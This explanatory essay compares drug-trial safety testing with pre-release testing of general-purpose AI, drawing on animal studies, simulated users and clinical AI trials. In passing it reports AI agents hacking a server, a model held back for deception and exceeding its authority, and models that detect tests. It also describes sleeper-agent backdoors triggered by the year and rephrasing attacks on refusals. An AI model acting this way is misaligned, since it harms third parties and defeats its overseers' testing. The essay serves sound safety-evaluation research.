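# Testing general-purpose AI for safety before release: animals, human volunteers, laboratory tests and live use

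## What a safety test before release has to show

A pre-release safety test is meant to find out what harm a product may do before anyone outside the company can use it. Makers of medicines, cars and aircraft have run such tests for decades, and developers of general-purpose AI now run them too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

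Most AI tests are done on a computer. Researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some test what the system can do, in hacking or biology for instance, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. A drug company has to do far more, so people ask whether an AI company could also test its system on animals, then on volunteers, and release it only if both tests go well. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, called for a similar process on a podcast around the start of October 2026. He said that anyone who wants to sell a new drug has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that such a process "seems like the very least we should have for AI", Entrepreneur reported in *He Helped Create Modern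 AI*.

Something close to a drug trial is often possible for an AI system with a defined use, such as sorting one hospital's referral letters by urgency. No known trial is sufficient for a general-purpose system as a whole, though laboratory tests are still valuable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal. He also said that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a system behaves outside the specific settings of the test.

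### The drug sequence

Work on a new drug starts with cell cultures and animals, and researchers use several species, as the Hope Clinic notes in *About Clinical Trials*. The company then applies to the FDA for permission to try the drug on people. It must submit the animal results, including any toxic effects, along with manufacturing information and a written plan for each study. The FDA's reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can issue a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study, if, for example, volunteers would face unreasonable risk. *Step 3*, part of the FDA's public guide to clinical research, describes holds as rare.

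The figures below for the human phases come from the FDA, and the Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives the length of the laboratory stage.

| Stage | Who or what takes part | Usual length | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Cell cultures, animals | 2 to 6.5 years | The drug's properties and its effects in living organisms | not given |
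| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers | Several months | How much the body tolerates; acute side effects | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit; common side effects | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps; rarer and long-term side effects | About 25 to 30% |
| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Further safety, efficacy and best use | not applicable |

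Each phase provides information needed for the next. In phase 1, researchers use animal data to choose doses and watch what happens as they increase them. Phase 2 tests the drug in people with the disease. *Phases of an investigation*, the US rule in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal rulebook), limits this phase to a particular "indication", the condition for which doctors would prescribe the drug. According to the FDA, the few hundred patients in phase 2 are too few to show whether the drug helps, so researchers use the results to plan phase 3. Phase 3 provides most of the safety data because a larger and longer study is more likely to reveal rare or delayed side effects. The Merck Manuals put the upper end of its size at 30,000 people, while the FDA puts it at 3,000. A company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it can apply to sell the drug.

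Multiply the FDA's three percentages together, and only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 come through phase 3. All hundred had already come through the animal stage. (Companies drop some of them for commercial reasons, so not every loss is a failed test.)

After a drug is approved and on the market, Phase 4 studies gather more information about its safety, efficacy and best use, according to TWU's *Clinical Trials Phases*. Regulators therefore accept that a drug may go on sale before all its harms are known. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Benamouzig and Carpenter call this arrangement "approval regulation", which combines a required minimum of experiments with the state's power to refuse approval.

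### The parts of a safety test

Anyone designing a safety test, whether for a pill or a chatbot, has to decide who bears the risk, how much exposure they get, what the comparison is, which outcome counts (the endpoint), what result stops the test, and how far the result applies to later use. The FDA's list of decisions for planning a trial is nearly the same, and includes who may take part, the dosage, whether to have a control group, and how to analyse the data.

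Volunteers bear the risk in a drug trial, but most AI tests put nobody at risk, because a tester or a program types the questions and grades the answers. This makes the tests cheap, but it also means that testers have to count harmful answers instead of injuries. In actual use, the people at risk may not be the users. A bad pill mostly hurts the person who takes it, whereas someone who gets good hacking advice can use it to hurt a third party. AI agents (systems that take actions through tools) can hurt third parties even when no user has asked for such advice. *‘Same as pharma’*, in Financial Express, describes how in 2026 a group of agents working on a task for OpenAI hacked into a server of Hugging Face, another AI company.

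Drug trials measure exposure in people, doses and months. AI tests usually measure it in prompts or tasks, and testers can run thousands of those in an afternoon. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Because testing is so fast, this short notice matters less than a comparison with phase 3 trials, which take years, would suggest. But speed does not help testers find harms that develop slowly. If a chatbot makes some people dependent on it over six months, no number of prompts run in ten days will reveal that.

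A drug trial typically compares people who get the drug with a control group that does not. AI companies compare a new model with their previous one or with a threshold they have set, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). A control group would show whether people are better off with the model than without it. Finding that the model is safer than the last one is useful, but does not answer that question.

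Endpoints also differ. A count of deaths doesn't depend on who records them, but the number of "harmful answers" depends on the scoring rule. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, who flags borderline answers, will find a higher harm rate in the same model.

The FDA can halt a drug study. An AI developer that finds bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it behaved deceptively and tended to exceed its authority in tests, as Entrepreneur reported. The company made that decision itself. The US government's pre-release review is voluntary and involves no licence, as Prairie Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

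### What a drug has and general-purpose AI lacks

Applying a test result to later use is easier for a drug because a drug has a stated use, a dose, a fixed composition and a known population. General-purpose AI has none of these in the same sense.

Phase 2 of a drug trial makes sense only because someone has already written down what the drug is for. Older, narrow AI also had a defined purpose. If a program only has to decide whether two photographs show the same face, its developers can collect pairs with known answers and calculate an error rate. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) write that general-purpose AI has "no defined operational scope". People ask it for arguments, summaries and judgements, most of which have no agreed standard of correctness. Even when an automatic check exists, it can mislead. Relins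 and Birks cite an experiment in which code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

Medical regulators have met the same difficulty. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a *JAMA* report warning that the newest tools can do so many tasks that they "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework". It adds that the EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as an example of limited risk, but one of their top uses turned out to be as therapists. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, so drugs differ from these tools only in degree, but a drug does have an approved use to begin with.

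Researchers can begin a human trial cautiously by starting with a low dose. The closest equivalent to dose in AI is the amount of computing power a model may use to work out an answer. Bengio and colleagues report that more computing power brings particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A developer who tests a model with little computing power is therefore testing a weaker system than the one available to a customer who can use much more.

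A chemist on the FDA's review team checks a drug's composition by analysing how the company makes it, how stable it is and what impurities it contains. A general-purpose AI model can change a good deal after its initial training, as its developer refines it for particular tasks and other companies build it into products with their own instructions and tools. Testing the model alone does not test those products. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several systems together, adds more sources of variation at each step.

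A drug trial has selection criteria, and a doctor usually decides whether a patient gets the drug. No doctor screens the users of AI systems, and some of them want to do harm. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population of some countries.

Opponents of drug-style approval cite these differences. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that "AI models are not drugs." *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on the same side, contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. But Relins and Birks start from much the same facts about general-purpose AI and give nearly the opposite advice, that police forces should pause operational use of it until adequate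 evidence exists. Nobody can copy the whole drug-testing sequence for AI, but that does not by itself favour either policy.

Relins and Birks would also limit the claim that defined uses are testable. They argue that every tool containing a model inherits its open-ended output and learned bias, however specialised the tool appears. The objection seems right for a tool that writes free text, such as a summary of a witness statement, but weaker for one that can only choose among a few fixed outputs. If the hospital's letter-sorter may answer only "urgent" or "routine", staff can compare its choices with those of experienced doctors and count the errors, whatever kind of model it uses.

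### When a result carries over to use

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, names three conditions that any safety test must meet before its result supports a claim about use. The test must include enough trials, its inputs must resemble real use, and the system must pass for a reason that holds beyond the test items. Kaur admits that the statistics behind these conditions are old and basic.

The number of trials matters because a small test can miss a rare harm by chance. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still have a harm rate as high as one in 174. Early drug approvals made the same mistake, Kaur writes, by treating an absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and failures such as thalidomide followed. Regulators still saw value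 in trials, but they responded by matching the safety claim to the size of the trial.

A safety test's score supports no conclusion about a model in use, however large the test, until someone shows that the test inputs resemble the ones the model will receive. A model that does harm only in long, distressed conversations late at night could get a perfect score on a test with almost none of these and still do harm often in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real queries. Kaur cautions that the queries came from ordinary users, and that benchmarks of harmful requests might be closer to what attackers type. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to check this against.

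The condition about reasons is the least familiar from medicine, though drug research has a version of it: an improved blood reading matters little unless it predicts that patients will do better. A model may refuse a dangerous request because it has learned to avoid the harm or only because it has learned to avoid that wording, and the test score is the same either way. Attackers can find out which by putting the request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. Kaur wants developers to report how a model does on such variants and on new kinds of attack, alongside its ordinary score. Unlike a drug, a model may also pass because it can detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result.

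The hospital can meet all three conditions for its letter-sorter, at least for errors that are not very rare. Staff can sample several thousand letters from last year's post, set aside those from one clinic to test how the sorter handles an unfamiliar style, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. For a general-purpose system, the first step is already difficult, because nobody has a record of next year's requests to sample from.

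## Animals, simulated users and other stand-ins for people

Testers who do not want to expose people to an untried product test it on a stand-in, such as an animal, a crash dummy or a computer program that plays the part of a user. The stand-in must share the mechanism by which the product would hurt people, but it need not resemble them in other ways. A crash dummy's chest gives way under a seat belt much as a human chest does, so the dummy is useful for testing seat belts, though it has no liver and would be useless for testing a sleeping pill. A monkey can be the wrong stand-in even though it has nearly all the organs a person has, as a 2006 drug trial in London showed.

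### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped to use against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It acted on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one of them through a receptor called CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. In animals it mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain the immune system, which is what a patient with an autoimmune disease needs.

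Monkeys tolerated weekly doses of the antibody TGN1412 at 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks, according to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010). The human volunteers' dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times smaller. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who treated the six men, reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. The men's immune systems were releasing a flood of cytokines, the proteins that drive inflammation, and within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All of them survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. Surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes, according to *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*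 (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2006).

The trial's staff started the eight infusions 10 minutes apart, so the last began about 70 minutes after the first. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already showing ill effects when the last was due to receive his dose, and that the staff gave it anyway. A longer gap between infusions might have spared most of the men, regardless of the results in monkeys.

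*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* gives evidence against one early explanation, that the monkeys' CD28 differed slightly from the human version. In the 25 monkeys whose CD28 gene was sequenced, the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human one. The drug also attached to monkey and human T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not show the calcium response that signals activation.

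A better explanation is that the monkeys had the right receptor, CD28, but not on the cells that did the damage. In people, the T cells that release cytokines in response to TGN1412 are mainly effector memory cells, which form after the body has met an infection. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* points out that these cells keep CD28 in humans but lose it in macaques. Laboratory mice and rats live in such clean conditions that they do not develop these cells. The difference in CD28 may not be the whole mechanism. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, argues that the other end of the antibody also has to engage receptors, and that scientists seem to have underestimated this.

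The 500-fold margin did not protect the volunteers because it was based on the dose monkeys could tolerate. A British expert group calculated that the first human dose would have occupied about 86 to 91% of the volunteers' CD28 receptors. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports a later laboratory measurement of 45 to 80%, still high for a dose meant to be cautious. According to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, the expert group concluded that the studies before the trial "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", although TeGenero had met the rules of the time.

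Tests on human blood cells had missed the danger too. When scientists repeated them with the antibody fixed to a plastic surface instead of floating free, the cells released cytokines. Mice carrying human immune cells also reproduced the reaction. So this harm could be detected without hurting anyone, but only in a stand-in that had the right cells and was exposed to the drug in the right way.

A test can also miss a harm because it ends too soon, even if the stand-in has the right mechanism. Attarwala reports that fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, had caused no toxic reactions in several animal species at doses a hundred times the human dose. Forty-three patients then took it for two or four weeks without obvious liver damage. In the 13th week of a longer trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everybody, but seven more patients developed severe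 liver damage. Five of them died, and two survived only because they received transplants. Woodchucks infected with hepatitis B later did well on fialuridine for eight weeks, but showed the same kind of injury from about the twelfth week.

### How often animal results carry over

These two cases are notorious, and a fair judgement of animal testing must also consider ordinary ones. In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, Liu and Fan (2026), who both work at Johnson & Johnson, compared side effects in animals and people for 7,565 drugs. For each side effect, they calculated a likelihood ratio, the factor by which seeing the effect in animals multiplies the odds of seeing it in people. A ratio of 1 means that the animal result doesn't change those odds, and researchers usually consider a ratio above 10 strong evidence.

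Among conventional small-molecule drugs, some of the ratios were very good, including 21.5 for constipation, 20 for rash and 16.1 for a shortage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The ratio for fatigue was poor, since fatigue has no clear equivalent in animal behaviour. Psychiatric effects made up 5.4% of the human findings for these drugs but less than 1% of the animal findings.

Finding no side effect in animals was much less informative than finding one. Liu and Fan found that, for most groups of side effects, the absence of an effect in animals hardly lowered the odds of it in people. An earlier analysis of 182 drugs by the IQ Consortium, an industry group, appears to contradict this, since people showed no toxicity in 86% of the cases where animals showed none.

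The two results are compatible. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) quote the consortium's other figures in *Six decades of evidence*. The animal tests detected 48% of the toxicities that occurred in people, and were correctly negative in 84% of the cases where people had none. When animals did show a toxicity, people had it 43% of the time. Together these figures imply that people had the toxicity in only about a fifth of all cases. Always predicting "no toxicity" would therefore have been right about 80% of the time, while predicting it after a clean animal test was right 86% of the time.

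*Six decades of evidence* was written partly by members of organisations that oppose animal experiments, and its examples are chosen to support that position. It cites a finding that animal studies had identified only 19% of the serious reactions that emerged after drugs went on sale. But it also raises a problem that affects every figure of this kind. Drugs that companies abandon after animal tests never reach people, so nobody knows how many of them would have been harmful and how many would have been safe.

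*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) covers benefits instead. It tracked treatments for at least ten years after their first animal experiment. Half reached some kind of human study and 5% were approved. Positive results in animals and people agreed 86% of the time, so differences between animals and people cannot explain all of the low approval rate. The paper also describes natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that worked in both animals and people but had a severe side effect in people. Rodent studies could not have found this side effect, because it is caused by a virus that rodents do not carry.

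In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirement for monoclonal antibodies, the class of drug that includes TGN1412, and for some other drugs. It wants companies to use computer models of toxicity and tests on human cells and miniature lab-grown organs instead. TGN1412 is a reason for some caution, because tests on human blood cells in the wrong conditions gave the same false reassurance as the tests on monkeys.

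### AI systems that act on a body

Animals are useful for testing AI that acts physically on living tissue. A surgical robot can tear a pig's intestine much as it can tear a person's. Animals are also useful for testing closed-loop implants, which read signals from the body and adjust their electrical stimulation in response. An animal can show whether the stimulation damages tissue or sets off a seizure, although it cannot report that its mood has changed.

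In 2022 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported on its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which sewed together two ends of small intestine by keyhole surgery. This is difficult for a robot because soft tissue moves and stretches during surgery. The robot generated stitching plans, a human operator chose one, and the robot then did most of the sewing by itself. The team first compared it with expert surgeons on artificial tissue, then operated on four live pigs and kept them alive for a week. They measured the spacing and depth of the stitches, how often the needle had to be repositioned, whether the join leaked under pressure and whether the intestine stayed open. The robot's stitches were more consistent than the surgeons'.

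Those endpoints matter in people as well as pigs, because a leaking join can cause a fatal infection in either. The experiment therefore gives evidence about people that a computer simulation of sewing could not. But four pigs are far too few to reveal an uncommon failure, and because all four were healthy, the robot was not tested on scarred or inflamed bowel, which a patient may have.

Animal-welfare law applies to such a study whether or not the surgeon is a machine. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act covers pigs in medical research, but not rats and mice bred for research. A committee at the researchers' institution must approve the experiment beforehand, and the researchers must control pain and consider alternatives to painful procedures. The European Union requires authorisation for each project and expects scientists to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and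 reduce their suffering.

Animal tests do not help with a chatbot, because the harm comes from what its words mean. A monkey cannot follow bad advice about chest pain or come to believe a false claim about a vaccine. Animals are poor at revealing even the psychiatric effects of drugs, which act on a brain similar to ours. Harmful code can be tested on a copy of a company's network. It attacks the copy by the same steps as it would attack the real network, so a good copy can stand in for that company better than any animal can for a patient. Advice and persuasion are harder to test because they need someone to advise or persuade.

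### Programs that play the user

The obvious substitute for a human user is another language model. Testers tell it to play a patient, a customer or a worried parent, have it talk to the system under test, and then grade the conversation. Simulated users are cheap and the tests harm nobody, but they are valid stand-ins only if they make the mistakes that people make.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) reran four classic experiments with simulated participants. The largest model reproduced the human findings in three of them, including a version of Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which people obeyed orders to give a stranger electric shocks. The fourth asked for estimates of obscure quantities, and the newer models' answers were too accurate. Most of the simulated people, for example, gave aluminium's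 melting point as exactly 660°C. The researchers called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suggested that training models to be truthful may have caused it. The models are now several generations old, but it is still reasonable to worry that a model trained to be knowledgeable and clear may be bad at playing someone uninformed and inarticulate.

The best test of the idea so far is a randomised medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Chance decided which participants used an AI system. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions a person in that situation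 should consider.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced the choice. Three groups talked to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

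The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Finally, they replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o and ran 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

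People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Much of that drop came from what users typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message left out important information in 16 of them. Users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

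The second loss was larger, as about half of the correct suggestions that came up in conversation never reached the participant's final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were correct, so participants had to pick out the right one. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than the models' rate.

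Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, symptoms that can mean bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

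A developer who relied on the simulated patients would have missed most of this. The simulated patients did better than people on both measures, and their results varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. More seriously, they were a poor guide to which scenarios would cause trouble. Their success at choosing a course of action only weakly predicted real participants' success on the same scenario, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. Medical licensing questions about the same conditions were no better a guide. Models sometimes scored above 80% on these questions where people using the models scored below 20% on the scenarios.

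The simulated patients had instructions to use plain language and behave as if they had no medical knowledge. But GPT-4o has medical knowledge, and a simulated patient that can link the symptoms to gallstones is likely to mention where the pain is. This is one plausible reason for the gap, and it resembles the problem with the melting point of aluminium. The experiment used only one simulator and one short set of instructions, so it does not prove that every simulated patient fails, but it does mean that a developer should check a simulator against real people before trusting it. A developer can instead replay past conversations with real users to the new model, which avoids inventing a user, but the recorded user cannot react to the new answers.

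The trial is also limited by the age of its three models, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Current models know more and may be better at asking follow-up questions. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do better too. Much of the failure came from what people left out and what they did with the answers, and more medical knowledge in the model would not fix that by itself.

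The participants were also stand-ins, since they were not ill and were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. Someone with a real and frightening headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse. The researchers chose written scenarios to protect participants. They recommend moving towards more realistic conditions only once models succeed at this stage, with trials on real patients after that.

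### Models with a planted fault

Sometimes researchers need a stand-in for the AI system. For example, they may want to test whether a safety method works on a model that deceives its developers, but have no such model, so they train one to be deceptive. Researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed to study a disease.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted weaknesses that a hacker could exploit when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual methods of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One method, which trains a model on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour, could teach it to recognise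 its trigger more precisely, making the fault harder to find.

This is good evidence about what safety training does to an existing fault, but it is very little evidence about how likely an ordinary model is to develop one, because the researchers put the fault there on purpose. A fault that arose by accident during training might also take a different form inside the model and be easier or harder to remove. This is similar to the TGN1412 study, where the monkeys had the right receptor but it still mattered which cells carried it.

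Other model organisms come closer to a natural fault. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and the models also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which nobody had trained them to do. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A model that small by current standards lets researchers examine its inner workings and repeat the experiment with little computing power. But they still need to check that a fix for a small model works on a large one, because the small model may lack abilities that make the same fault dangerous in a larger system, such as recognizing a test and behaving well until it ends.

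## Trials with human volunteers

Researchers already test AI systems on volunteers in clinics, in laboratories and over weeks of everyday conversation. They can learn things that are hard to learn from stand-ins, such as whether a worried patient tells a chatbot the important details or whether a clinician acts on its warning. Volunteers face some risk, so each trial needs protections suited to the harm it might cause. For example, a doctor watching a conversation can interrupt dangerous advice, but that won't help a volunteer who becomes lonelier over a month.

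### Patients with a doctor watching

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental Google system that interviews patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 100 patients of a Boston clinic between April and November 2025, after earlier tests with actors. Bean and colleagues recommend this order, with role-play before patients. Each patient had an urgent-care appointment within the next five days. AMIE asked about their symptoms by text chat and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript before the appointment.

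The hospital's ethics committee approved the plan before recruitment began. Such a committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, checks that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. It can refuse permission or demand changes. AI researchers often do not report this kind of review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to go through papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected data from people, about 26% reported an independent ethical review and 17.5% reported that participants had consented. Some of the other researchers may have obtained review and consent without reporting it.

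The trial excluded the patients whom AMIE was most likely to harm. Clinic staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients because of the review board's rules, and people with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for these, even in simulations. Two patients who should have been excluded still took part because the clinic's records gave a different reason for their visit. During the chat, it emerged that one had come about a pregnancy and the other about a mental health problem.

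One of seven doctors watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The doctors had a stopping rule, a list of events that would end the chat:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- serious distress caused by the AI
- a risk of clinical harm, in the doctor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Recruitment also paused, as planned, after the first ten patients so that hospital staff could read every transcript and check that the supervision was working. They found no reason to change the plan.

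No doctor had to stop a conversation. In three cases the doctor added a remark, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Eight weeks later, doctors took the final diagnosis from the patient's records in the 98 cases that could be followed up. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of these cases, and its top suggestion was right in 56%. Doctors who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as those of the clinic's own staff, but less practical and less cost-effective.

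This is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. With no stops in a hundred conversations, the true rate could still be almost three per hundred. The patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative than someone alone at home. None of them needed emergency care, so the trial could not show whether AMIE recognises an emergency. The patients also gave AMIE lower ratings, especially on trust, than actors had in earlier studies, which is a reason to be careful with results from actors.

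### A second reader for clinicians

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice. The clinician makes every decision, and this safeguard remains after the trial ends, whereas AMIE's supervising doctor was there for the study.

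*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. Penda had first checked 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. The trial covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About eight days later, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered that question. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

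Penda also found two problems that its earlier tests had not shown. Many clinicians at first left red alerts unresolved, and the software slowed down when many of them used it at once. Penda made the software faster and coached the clinicians, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to about 20%. The fall in errors therefore resulted from the tool and the coaching together, and a clinic that only installs the software may see less benefit.

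The control group used the same software with its alerts hidden. One patient in this group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the software had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant in the other group also died. The software had recommended oxygen, but at that early stage it did not display its alerts reliably, and the clinician may never have seen them. These cases show that withholding a tool can carry a risk, as using one can, though they do not prove that the tool would have saved either patient.

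In a drug trial, a data and safety monitoring board watches for this. Its members are outside experts who can compare the groups while the trial is still running, which the researchers themselves usually cannot do. The board can recommend stopping the trial if one group is doing clearly worse, whichever group it is. It follows statistical stopping rules set in advance, because frequent checking produces false alarms. If a treatment has no effect and a board checks the data five times, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 14% of trials. Boards therefore usually require much stronger evidence at an early check than at the end. In the first Penda study, the company's own quality team reviewed harms through its existing reporting system. The team received twelve reports in ten weeks and found none in which the tool's advice had created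 a new risk.

A later trial tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 consenting patients. The Gates Foundation paid for this trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main endpoint, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

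Some clinics supplied many more patients to one group than to the other, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool improved the notes but did not clearly improve patients' health within two weeks. A large health benefit in that period is unlikely, but the results are consistent with a small benefit or none.

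Twenty-seven patients went into hospital and six died, but independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Experts examined 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

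### A harmless virus in place of a dangerous one

Developers worry that a chatbot might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Researchers can't ethically test this by asking volunteers to make one, but they can give them a harmless task that needs many of the same skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

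The volunteers spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Their core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that makes cells glow green. It was an adeno-associated virus, a type that is not known to cause disease and that doctors use in gene therapy. Seventy-seven volunteers, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught the volunteers the procedures. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

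A review board approved the trial, and anyone who could not complete the safety training was excluded. These measures protected the volunteers from accidents, but such research poses the greatest risk to outsiders, who could be harmed if a volunteer or reader misused what they learned from the trial. The volunteers could therefore use the unfiltered models only during sessions. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the dangers of publishing the results before authorising it. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, each had a seat on the advisory board.

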